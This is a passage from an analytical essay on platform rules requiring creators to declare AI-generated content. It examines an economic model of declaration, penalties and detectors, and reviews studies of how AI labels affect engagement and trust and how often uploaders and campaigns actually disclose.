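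If AI costs even less, the platform stops using the penalty sooner and more suddenly. With a cost of 0.01 instead of 0.15, the best penalty drops directly from about 0.60 to zero at a v of roughly 1.29.

For similar reasons, better detection can reduce the platform's profit. When v = 1.7 and there is no declaration rule, everybody uses AI and the detector labels what it finds. Raising its accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 puts labels on more items that viewers would otherwise have enjoyed at full value, and average engagement falls from 1.19 to about 1.11. At lower values of v, a better detector helps because it discourages creators from using AI where handmade work would draw more viewers. Under a declaration rule, better detection makes no difference as long as nobody conceals their AI use, and it lowers profit once some creators do. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong,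 2026) cites a separate model by Chen, Ke and Shin in which the most accurate detector also need not be the best one for the platform.

The platform is better off with a declaration rule only in a middle range, where AI is moderately good and moderately cheap. At v = 1.2, with the other values as before, the platform benefits if AI work costs between about 9 and 72 per cent of what handmade work costs. When AI saves very little, creators rarely use it where it would lose viewers, so the rule has little to correct and the labels just put people off. When AI is nearly free, most creators would rather use it and accept the label than work by hand. The rule then labels nearly all of that work, whereas a detector alone would miss some of it.

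Judging by Wu and colleagues' algebra, the range's lower limit on quality is the level at which creators first find AI worth using, so below it the rule has nothing to apply to. They instead attribute the limit to the rule suppressing weak AI content without enough gain in engagement.

In the range where the best penalty is zero, the platform always earns more with no declaration rule than with one, so it would drop the rule if it could. Where the law requires a rule, as in India, the platform's cheapest option would be to ask uploaders to declare AI content and punish nobody.

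### Who pays for the rule

In the model, the rule always leaves creators as a group worse off. In the example with v = 1, it raises the platform's income per creator from 0.24 to 0.26 and lowers the average creator's profit from 0.35 to 0.29. No creator gains, because none of the three options becomes more profitable. A declared item always carries a label, whereas without the rule it would carry one only if the detector caught it. A concealed item now risks the penalty and the loss of trust as well. Working by hand pays the same as before.

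The model makes the shaky assumption that a handmade item's value stays at 1 whatever the rule. Requiring labels on AI work therefore never makes viewers value unlabelled work more. If it did, people who work by hand would gain from the rule, and the total could be different.

For viewers, the rule always increases transparency, which Wu and colleagues define as the share of content that is either handmade or labelled as AI. In the example, it rises from 67 per cent to 100 per cent. The rule also moves some creators away from AI, so average quality, measured before any discount for labels, rises if AI items are worse than handmade ones and falls if they are better.

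The platform's own profit doesn't rise steadily with AI quality either. Under the rule, average engagement in the example falls from 1 at v = 0.5, where nobody yet uses AI, to about 0.87 at v near 0.87, then recovers. It falls because each improvement draws in creators who save money by switching to AI but lose viewers by carrying a label. The paper also reports a second dip when AI saves little, but under its own formula, profit rises throughout the range where that dip should be. A dip there would require k to be above 1, meaning that viewers reward creators for getting caught.

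Chaimanowong addresses the same conflict over cost without a detector or a declaration. In his model, AI output costs nothing to make and is concentrated in certain kinds of content, leaving too little of others. The platform pays creators a supplement based on what they post, not how they made it, and a suitable scheme makes it worthwhile for more of them to produce valuable content by hand. This could work on people who post for the platform's money, but it does nothing about someone a government pays to post fakes.

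### Testing the assumptions

The model uses a single number, β, for both kinds of detector accuracy, so at β = 0.6 the detector catches 60 per cent of hidden AI items and wrongly flags 40 per cent of handmade ones. No platform could accept that, and real users of detectors don't treat the two errors alike. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, let a decision-maker cap one error rate first, and their strict cap allows false positives on at most 0.5 per cent of human-made text. Only one of the tools they tested, Pangram, met it without losing accuracy. With any other tool, a platform that protects honest users this carefully is less likely to catch concealment. Equal error rates also make no sense when β is low, since a detector that caught 20 per cent of AI items would have to flag 80 per cent of handmade ones. The β in the table is therefore best read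 as the detection probability alone, with the false positive rate as a separate number.

False positives do no harm in the model because wrongly flagged creators always appeal and win, so they are never penalized. In their survey of public law enforcement for an economics dictionary, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence just as letting the guilty off does, because both mistakes shrink the difference in expected penalty between offending and obeying. With the model's numbers and no appeals, a concealer would be penalized six times in ten and a person working by hand four times in ten. A penalty of 1 would then make concealing less attractive relative to working by hand by only 0.2, instead of 0.6.

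The problem gets worse as penalties grow. If a platform set the penalty at 19 to deter deceivers and kept its false positive rate to 0.5 per cent, people who don't use AI would lose an average of 0.095 per item. That is almost a tenth of the item's value, before counting any harm from viewers who believed the accusation. Some would label their own photographs as AI to be safe, or stop posting.

Appeals also take effort in practice. The Chinese illustrators spent time livestreaming their drawing, and India's rules provide no appeal. Courts can shift some of the burden to the platform. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a ruling that requires platforms to give a reasonable explanation of their algorithm if they use it to remove content as AI-generated.

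Each creator in the model posts one item and disappears, but most real ones post again, which helps the platform. At a detection probability of 0.05 per item, someone who conceals AI in 20 posts has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once, if each check is independent. If the platform then closes the account, the creator loses all its future earnings. For a channel that expects the equivalent of fifty more such items, that is a penalty of 50, far above the 19 in the table. An operator with a stock of throwaway accounts loses almost nothing. The case for raising penalties with each offence is less clear. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, found that a heavier fine for a second offence may be best in one of their four cases, a lighter fine in another, and the same fine in the other two, depending on what people gain from offending.

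The model also treats β as a fixed property of the detector, but it depends on what uploaders know. In *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a digital art platform that first made disclosure mandatory and later began to label works automatically from their metadata. They compared behaviour just before and just after each change. Evasion fell after the first change and rebounded after the second, because creators had worked out how the predictable check worked. Other events around the same dates could have affected these comparisons, but the pattern fits the formula well. With f = 0.3 and a penalty equal to the item's full value, creators declare only while they think the detection probability is above about 0.4. A vague threat can keep their estimate above that level, but once everyone knows that the check reads metadata, the estimate falls close to zero for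 anyone who can take a screenshot.

The model's largest omission is the harm to people who are fooled. When a viewer believes a fake, the platform's profit doesn't fall, except through the trust discount on creators it has exposed. In the standard theory that Polinsky and Shavell survey, the best fine for a fixed detection probability is the victim's loss divided by that probability, so that an offender pays for the harm on average. This fine may be too small to deter a tempted creator. If hiding some generative fill does harm worth 0.05 and the platform catches one case in five, the fine is 0.25, and a creator with an f of 0.3 would still conceal it. The fine can also be larger than deterrence requires. A fake that earns its maker 1 and costs other people 5, with one chance in twenty of detection, calls for a fine of 100, while the uploader's formula gives 19. The platform in the model instead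 drops the penalty once AI content draws a large enough audience, even though a fake with a larger audience misleads more people.

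## What a label costs the uploader, and what a missing label tells viewers

The uploader's choice depends heavily on f, the share of an item's value that remains after it is labelled. Researchers have estimated this share, or something close to it, by showing people the same content with and without a label and tracking outcomes after platforms began to require labels. Most found a loss, ranging from a few per cent of likes to about half of sales, but a few found no loss or a gain.

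### What people lose by declaring

Ordinary social media posts seem to lose little when labelled. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure rule, ran eight experiments, and found that labels reduced engagement. According to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary of their paper in the newsletter Science Says, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts that viewers knew to be AI-made received 7 to 8 per cent fewer likes. If income follows likes, f is about 0.92 for these creators. Even if the platform caught only one concealer in twenty, creators would declare as long as getting caught cost them at least 1.6 times the item's value in penalty and lost audience combined.

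The loss occurred because viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not cause it. The loss disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require skill, as Photoshop's Neural Filters do.

Posts that depend on a personal connection should then lose more, and they did in two online experiments reported in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026). Almost 700 people saw identical posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. According to Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, written for Copenhagen Business School, the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement with an emotional post, such as a travel influencer's sunset, by about 46 percentage points, and "AI-enhanced" lowered it by about 24. For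 a post that gave practical information, the losses were about 27 and 13 points. These reactions in an experiment don't translate directly into lost income, but they suggest that f differs a lot between two posts by the same creator.

The loss shrank by about 13 points when participants learned only after seeing an emotional post that AI had enhanced it. Fully AI-generated posts lost just as much whether participants learned before or after. A late label would therefore reduce what someone like the finance creator loses by declaring, but the EU's code of practice rules it out because it calls for a notice at first exposure.

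Disclosure can hurt uploaders much more where people spend money. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required creators since August 2023 to explain how their projects use AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared AI projects with all other projects before and after the change. The rule cut the funds that AI projects raised by 39.8 per cent and their number of backers by 23.9 per cent, which implies that the average pledge shrank by about a fifth. Projects that relied more heavily on AI lost more. Specific and sincere-sounding explanations reduced the loss, while very enthusiastic ones increased it, apparently because readers suspected the creators of exaggerating what their AI could do.

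Part of the 39.8 per cent may reflect which creators disclosed their AI use rather than how backers reacted. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by keywords, so a project whose creator used AI but never mentioned it would have counted as non-AI. If creators with strong projects were more likely not to mention AI after August 2023, the remaining AI projects would have raised less money even if backers didn't care about AI use. However, in the experiments that Wang and Liang added, which assigned texts at random, people pledged less when a creator described heavier AI use.

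Advertisers have the clearest incentive to hide their use of AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarizes research in which ads created entirely by AI attracted up to 19 per cent more clicks than ads by human experts, while telling consumers about the AI cut clicks by 31.5 per cent. The 19 per cent comes from a field test on Google's banner ad network, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both figures applied to the same ad, it would get about 82 clicks with a label and 119 without one, for every 100 clicks on a human-made ad.

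Other evidence suggests that AI content does well when people don't recognize it. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard studied more than 16 billion ad impressions from 7,000 advertisers and found that AI ads performed best when consumers took them for human work. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) finds that AI writing on LinkedIn correlates with greater engagement, but people who write with AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

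### Admitting it and getting caught

A label can also hurt a creator's reputation, which affects later posts as well as the labelled one. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted people less after learning that they had used AI, even when the participants were comfortable with technology. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The abstract of the researchers' paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a creator can't expect viewers to be forgiving because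 the law required the label.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust to three judgements. People found the use of AI untypical of how the job is done, then doubted the person's commitment, and then their authenticity. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust encourages people to hide their use of AI and penalizes those who disclose it, even when their work is just as good.

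Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. This supports Wu and colleagues' assumption that viewers think less of a creator whom the platform has caught, beyond the effect of the label itself. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, found a similar pattern for organisations in a study that showed public health messages to 1,500 people. Those who learned at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17 per cent less of its information, but did not lose trust in the institution behind it. Trust in the institution fell more when people found out later.

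Schilke and Reimann conclude that admitting AI use may be the better policy. That holds for a person whose colleagues are likely to find out. But if the platform catches an uploader only one time in twenty, the expected extra loss of trust from being caught is a twentieth of the full amount, while the loss from declaring is certain.

### Why some studies find no loss

One field experiment found that a label can raise engagement and lower sales at the same time. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly varied what 152,634 shoppers saw on an Asian car-sales platform. When a summary of customer reviews listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, adding the label "AI-Generated" raised requests for a dealer appointment from about 2.5 to 3.0 per cent. But purchases fell from 70 among the 21,722 people who saw the summary without the label to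 38 among the 22,571 who saw it with the label. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (85 without it, 87 with it).

The paper's explanation is that shoppers believed the labelled summary more because they assumed an AI had worked through all the reviews. As a result, the strengths made a car seem worth a visit, and the weaknesses seemed too serious to ignore for a $62,000 purchase. This differs from TikTok, where the label made people feel further from a person, because people don't expect a personal bond with a review summary.

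Whether a label appears to hurt the uploader also depends on which outcome a study measures. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), tested policy messages and found that the label did not make them less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels used in most of these experiments. The label made an article seem less accurate and less interesting, but did not change readers' support for the policy the article discussed.

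This complicates the assumption that a deceiver's f is zero. A faked video of a bombed city persuades because viewers think it shows a real event, and a label destroys that belief if they notice it. An argument against a tax persuades through its reasons, which don't change when the reader learns that AI wrote them. A political operator who posts AI-written opinions may therefore lose little persuasion by declaring them, but could lose cover.

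Some studies that report no loss were unlikely to detect one. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports that 105 participants engaged with AI images equally whether the label was basic, moderate or very detailed. This gives little idea of what happens when a label is added to an unlabeled image. MediaScience tested four kinds of notice in video ads on 900 Americans and found no drop in measures such as recall, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. But people can remember an ad that they would never click on, and MediaScience ran the study with its own AI video platform, which would benefit from the result.

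A few results are positive for uploaders. Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, summarizes an experiment by Chen, Wang and Hao in which 479 people on a Chinese survey site judged a screenshot of a TikTok product video. Those who saw an AI notice rated the quality lower but were more inclined to engage, which the researchers attributed to novelty. Novelty wears off, but viewers' growing familiarity with AI content may help uploaders. A field experiment with many participants, reported in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, found that disclosure generally hurt realistic computer-generated influencers, but not among people who had dealt with such influencers before. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the trust penalty will fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

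Wording explains some of the remaining variation. Readers tend to assume the most extreme case. LeeYouk cites work by Altay and Gilardi, who traced scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to the belief that AI had written everything. In Copenhagen, a separate label for AI-enhanced work roughly halved the loss. More detail does not reliably help. It did on Kickstarter, but when *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* tested news articles on 40 readers, a detailed disclosure lowered trust and a one-line notice did not. A backer about to send money may want the details, while a news reader may wonder why the newspaper is explaining so much. With so few readers, the result could also be chance.

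Viewers must also notice the label. Experiments show it to people directly, but platforms often make it easy to miss. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that by Meta's own figures only about 0.006 per cent of users engaged with its AI labels. In May 2026 YouTube announced more prominent labels, below the player on ordinary videos and on top of the picture in Shorts. These should inform more viewers, but they also give uploaders more to lose by declaring AI use. If a platform hides the label, uploaders have less to lose, but declaring achieves very little.

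Finally, an experiment has a fixed audience, whereas a platform's recommendation system favours posts that people engage with. A label that reduces a post's early likes may therefore also reduce how many people see it later. If a platform also showed labelled posts to fewer people, f would fall further, whatever viewers thought of AI. YouTube promises not to do this, and Meta's reach limits apply to undeclared content, which makes hiding AI use less attractive without penalising people who declare it.

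### What viewers make of a missing label

When a platform puts a warning on some false headlines, readers become more likely to believe the headlines without one. Pennycook and colleagues called this the *implied truth effect* in 2020. Readers may assume that an unmarked headline has been checked and passed. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in marked headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in unmarked ones by about 0.011. Larger warnings increased both effects, and the rise stayed at roughly a third of the drop. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

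Unlike fact-checkers' labels, AI labels mark only a post's origin, not whether it is false, so the effect may not carry over to them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) by showing 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had taken place.

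Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of their wording. Among people who had seen a label, belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearest for real photographs, at 0.024. For AI images without a label it was 0.011, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Most of the measured rise was therefore a benefit, since people were right to believe the photographs.

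Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, varied the origin of an image separately from the truth of the claim beside it. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, split equally among the four combinations of true or false claims and human-made or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. For another group, the researchers mislabelled a third of the posts, leaving the label off some AI images and putting it on some photographs.

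Participants treated the label as a verdict on the claim rather than a reason to judge every post more carefully. Those who saw labels were more likely to reject false claims with AI images, but also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims illustrated with genuine photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The effects were modest. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9 per cent of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1 per cent when it wasn't.

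Someone who posts old footage with a false caption thus gains from a rule about AI without breaking it. The gain is less certain for someone who conceals an AI image. Participants in the mislabelled group were worse at spotting false claims with AI images than those who saw every AI image labelled, but this may only be because the unlabelled posts lacked a warning. It doesn't show that those posts became more convincing than they would have been with no labels anywhere. Altay and Gilardi, who studied text headlines, found no such spillover, so pictures may be more susceptible.

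Viewers relied on the labels even though they doubted them. In the group that saw every AI image correctly labelled, 67.3 per cent said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. The question may have prompted this answer. Still, people who suspect gaps in the labelling might be expected to discount a missing label, but these participants did not do so consistently.

### Why silence does not give liars away

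In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up revealing it, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) calls this result an *unravelling*.

Suppose five sellers have goods worth 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, and each can prove the value for free. If all stay silent, buyers can't tell the goods apart and offer the average, 50, so the seller with 100 does better by proving it. The other four goods are worth 37.5 on average, so the seller with 75 also proves it, which lowers the average to 25. The seller with 50 follows, and then the seller with 25, who would otherwise get 12.5. Buyers can then infer that the one silent seller's good is worthless, even though no law required anyone to disclose.

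Among uploaders, the same process would start with photographers proving that their pictures are real. Viewers would then conclude that a picture without proof is probably AI-generated, so uploaders would gain nothing by hiding their use of AI.

The argument holds only if proof is free and buyers understand it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete even in ordinary markets. Makers of healthy food tend to publish nutrition facts voluntarily, but makers of unhealthy food often don't until a law requires it.

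Uploaders who made something by hand would benefit from proving it, but they usually can't. A writer has no document showing that a person wrote the text. A photographer may have proof if the camera attached Content Credentials and they survived every copy, in which case YouTube shows a "captured with a camera" notice. An illustrator can livestream the drawing, as some in China did, but that takes considerable effort. A detector result of "not AI" proves little, since detectors miss some AI content.

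A declaration rule therefore does the opposite, requiring people with bad news to come forward while those with good news stay silent because they have nothing to declare. In the market with five sellers, silence ends up meaning that the good is worthless. If everyone obeyed a declaration rule, silence would mean that the content was human-made, so a liar who stays silent makes the same claim as every honest photographer.

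Even viewers who understood that some uploaders don't declare AI-generated posts would still be fooled by some of them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated and must be declared. If nobody declares, one unlabelled post in five is AI. If 180 are declared, only 20 of the remaining 820 posts are AI, or about one in forty. A sensible viewer should then be less suspicious of an unlabelled post than before the rule, and will be right about nearly all of them, except the 20 whose uploaders had the strongest reasons to stay silent.

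### How honest uploaders help the remaining liars

Labels can still do more good than harm for the public as a whole. In the German experiment, a labelled AI image lost 0.091 in credibility and an unlabelled image gained 0.019. If those effects stayed the same at any compliance rate, labels would lower total belief in AI images once uploaders declared about one in six. With the smaller gain of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, one in nine would be enough.

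This sum treats all AI images as equally harmful, though some do more harm than others. A hobbyist's labelled image of a tornado counts towards the loss in belief, but deceivers don't label their images, so those images only gain belief. The better everyone else complies, the more a missing label helps deceivers, and there is no evidence in the German or American data that viewers allow enough for the possibility of lying.

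This gain is small in the experiments, and it isn't firmly established for AI images. But the experiments all lasted about ten minutes and used labels that participants had never seen before. People who have seen reliable labels every day for years might trust unlabelled content more, or less if they keep discovering fakes that nobody labelled. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, most participants expected even rare mistakes to make users lose trust in a labelling system.

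When only some uploaders comply, those who do may also lose more trust. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles that were all human-written. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, but not when they believed all the profiles came from the same kind of author. A social media feed in which only some people label AI content is also a mixture, so a creator who labels a post loses trust, while the owner of a page like the one that posted the Haifa video gains trust because other people's labels make unlabeled posts seem more genuine.

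## How often people declare

How much a liar gains from other people's labels depends on how many of those people declare. In late 2025 TikTok announced that it carried 1.3 billion posts labelled as AI-generated. Calculating a compliance rate also requires the number of posts that should have been labelled but weren't, which TikTok cannot count. Researchers instead estimate the rate from samples of posts, advertisements or papers. They work out which ones were made with AI and check how many of those carry a declaration. They have found declarations on about two in five AI posts on TikTok and, by one estimate, on about one in forty AI-assisted papers in scientific journals.

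### TikTok and Instagram

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, studied search results on both platforms for the research group AI Forensics. In June 2025 they searched for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #pope, #health and their translations, from accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland, and examined the first 30 results for each. Two people judged by eye whether each post was AI-generated, because the researchers didn't trust AI detectors with short, blurry clips that often mix AI and real footage. The two saw only the images, without captions or labels, so a label could not sway them. After some practice they disagreed on about 4 per cent of posts.

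About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. The researchers reported that 58 per cent of those posts had neither a label nor a mention of AI in the caption on 16 June, and 41 per cent on 26 June. The second figure doesn't match their breakdown by country. On 26 June, 62 per cent of the AI posts in the Spanish results had a label or a mention of AI, compared with 45 per cent in the German results and 23 per cent in the Polish ones. Weighting these percentages by the number of AI posts in each country gives about 41 per cent with a declaration and 59 per cent without. The researchers seem to have swapped the two. If so, the share without a declaration hardly changed between the rounds.

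TikTok's rule was the same in all three countries, so the gap between Spain and Poland must have another cause. Each country had only about 50 or 60 AI posts per round, so a few prolific accounts could explain much of the difference.

Creators had applied all but one of the labels in these results. TikTok's automatic labels were almost absent, although the company had stated in a risk assessment for the EU that it labelled more than 4 million AI videos within a year.

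Creators declared 53 per cent of the posts that consisted entirely of AI imagery, but only 17 per cent of those that mixed AI with ordinary footage. TikTok's definition of AI content includes material that AI has only modified. Some people who add an AI clip to a video of stock footage may not realize this, like the finance creator who thought generative fill was too minor to mention. Others may realize it but fear that viewers will take the whole video for AI, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

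On Instagram the researchers found only 13 AI posts, three of which were labelled. One of the unlabelled posts was a video of invented street interviews with Iranians after the supposed fall of their government. Its caption called it satire and included the hashtag #ai, but viewers saw the hashtag only if they expanded the text. TikTok would have accepted that hashtag as a declaration, but Meta accepts only its official label. Meta also doesn't require users to declare still images, so some of the other unlabelled posts may not have broken any rule.

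More than 80 per cent of the AI posts in the TikTok results came from accounts that post almost nothing else. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) went on to monitor 354 such TikTok accounts from 13 August to 13 September 2025. To find the accounts, the researchers set up a new TikTok profile, watched AI videos to the end, skipped everything else, and listed the accounts that TikTok recommended. This method favours accounts that TikTok was already promoting. It also brought in a lot of Italian content, because the researchers worked from Italy, and many sexualized images of women, because the feed served more of whatever they had watched. The study's project page is AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025).

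Of the about 25,150 posts in the breakdown of labels, 55.4 per cent had no declaration. Creators had used TikTok's label on 30.3 per cent and had mentioned AI in the caption or hashtags of another 11.7 per cent. TikTok itself had labelled 1.4 per cent. For the remaining 1.2 per cent, TikTok's metadata seemed to record that the video was not AI-generated.

Only 38 creators declared every post, 112 never declared any, and 229 declared only some. Those 229 evidently found the label or knew that a hashtag would count, so they must have known that TikTok wants declarations. They may still have followed the rule, because TikTok requires a declaration only for realistic content. A creator who alternates cartoon animals with fake street interviews could label just the interviews and comply.

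Some creators removed the AI hashtags from a video for a day and then put them back, perhaps to test whether the hashtags affected its reach. Others were quite open about using AI. Of the accounts that mentioned AI in their captions, 85 per cent did so within the first 80 characters, which viewers can read without expanding the text.

Neither study found a meaningful difference in reach between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. Taken at face value, this means the creators had nothing to lose by declaring. The model of the uploader's choice predicts that such people will declare however small the chance of getting caught, yet most of these posts had no declaration. One explanation is that the model leaves out the effort of declaring, which is tiny but recurs with every upload, and the busiest account in the study posted 374 videos in a month. If TikTok almost never adds a missing label, creators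 have no reason to make even that effort. Another explanation is that labels do reduce reach, but the comparison hides this because creators who expect a label to hurt a video are most likely to leave it off.

### Misleading AI content

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* examined misleading content, where deceivers should be more common. Fact-checkers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on five topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They then sampled 500 posts per country on each of six platforms, with each post's chance of selection in proportion to its views. They identified the false or misleading posts, then noted which contained AI-made images or video and whether the platform or the creator had clearly labelled them.

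Of the misleading AI posts, 16.5 per cent had a visible label. Science Feedback describes its figures of 14 per cent for TikTok, 1.8 per cent for Facebook and 0.9 per cent for YouTube as each platform's own rate. That can't be right, because its other percentages suggest the sample contained only about 20 misleading AI posts from Facebook, and 1.8 per cent of 20 is less than half a post. The three figures add up to almost the overall rate, so they are probably shares of all the misleading AI posts, roughly 200 in total. If so, about a quarter of those on TikTok had a label, compared with about one in 25 on YouTube.

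People who post misleading AI content on TikTok therefore seem to declare it less often than the automated accounts, which declared about 42 per cent of their posts. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 42 per cent includes hashtags and captions, which fact-checkers looking for a clear label may not have counted. Creators in the other study used TikTok's official label on only 30 per cent of posts. The two samples also come from different countries and months, so they are weak evidence that deceivers declare less often, even though deceivers have an incentive not to declare.

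Label placement is a second possible cause of YouTube's low rate. YouTube put most of its labels in the expanded description at the time, and Meta put its labels in a post's menu, so some uploaders may have declared AI-generated content in a way the fact-checkers didn't count as clear. X and LinkedIn didn't require a declaration.

Health was the most common topic, making up 57 per cent of the misleading AI posts on TikTok and 61 per cent on YouTube. One YouTube channel showed only "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-made woman in a white coat with fake diplomas behind her. In a video with 61,700 views, she claimed that honey can raise testosterone, for which there is no solid evidence in humans. The channel earned money from YouTube and had no AI label. Its owner may only have wanted the income, but a label would have destroyed the authority that made people listen to her. The owner's reason for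 not labelling the videos was therefore closer to a deceiver's than to that of a creator who would lose a few per cent of likes.

### Political advertising

Campaigns should be easier to hold to a rule than anonymous channels, because they usually have to put their names on their advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American election advertising, has been listing AI-made advertisements from the 2026 midterm campaign. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, from May, counted 33, of which 48 per cent had a disclaimer about AI. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), from September, counted 164, of which 31 per cent had one. By 11 October the list had grown to 220 videos, with more than $137 million spent on them, and fewer than 30 per cent had a disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million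 on AI-made ads* (2026).

Disclosure therefore became less common as AI advertising spread. If the September list includes all 33 advertisements from May, about 27 per cent of the 131 additions had a disclaimer. Advertisements that didn't mention AI made up 69 per cent of the September list but 78 per cent of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with about $345,000 for each disclosed one.

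The true share without a disclaimer is probably even higher. The project found advertisements through news reports, the tracking firm AdImpact, its own coders, and searches for AI disclaimers. The searches could find only advertisements that had one. An undisclosed advertisement made the list only if somebody recognized the AI, which is easy with a deepfake of an opponent but hard with a few seconds of generated stock footage.

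Much of this failure to declare was legal, since no federal law requires a disclaimer. By June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI in political advertising, most often requiring a label on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Many of these laws apply only if the maker intends to harm a candidate. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* gives the example of Pratt, a Californian candidate who posted AI videos for his own campaign without a label and may not have needed one if he didn't mean them to harm a candidate or deceive voters. A political committee that ran the same videos as advertisements could still have to include a notice under California's AB 2355.

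Ridout and Franz (2026), who co-direct the Wesleyan project, attribute the missing disclosures to this patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported for the Associated Press that ads still lacked disclosures despite state laws. Nobody has yet checked the 220 videos state by state to separate those that broke a law from those that were not required to disclose anything, so the 70 per cent measures what voters could see, not how many campaigns broke the law.

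Campaigns may not have much to lose by disclosing. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an advertisement in which an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented speech about God and gender. Few viewers would believe the crayon scene was real. Ridout told Rogelberg that the misinformation in such advertisements may influence voters even when they recognize the AI. Labels likewise did not change how persuasive policy messages were in the experiments. If so, most campaigns would probably comply with a law that clearly required a label, but the label might not protect Talarico much.

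### Scientific papers

Most leading journals tell scientists to disclose AI assistance. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose their use of AI, 1,529 had no AI policy, 27 banned AI use, and two allowed it without disclosure.

He and Bu then estimated how much of the text in 5.2 million papers was written by AI, mainly from the abstracts. Their method estimates the proportion of AI text that best explains the words in a large group of papers, but doesn't identify individual papers as AI-written. The proportion rose from 2023 onwards, equally fast in journals with and without policies. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a statement about AI in the methods or acknowledgements, and found one in 76 of them. The disclosure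 rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

He and Bu suggest that the policies may be steering some researchers towards disclosure, since the disclosure rate is rising and two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy. But about 70 per cent of the journals had a policy. If papers were spread evenly across journals, roughly two thirds of the disclosing papers would have appeared in those journals even if the policies had no effect.

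Most of the policies permit AI use, so it isn't surprising that they failed to slow it. Still, in the model of the uploader's choice, a rule that people take seriously pushes some of them back to working by hand. These policies didn't change how much people used AI or, as far as anyone can see, how often they admitted it. Both results are what we would expect if authors thought they had almost no chance of getting caught.

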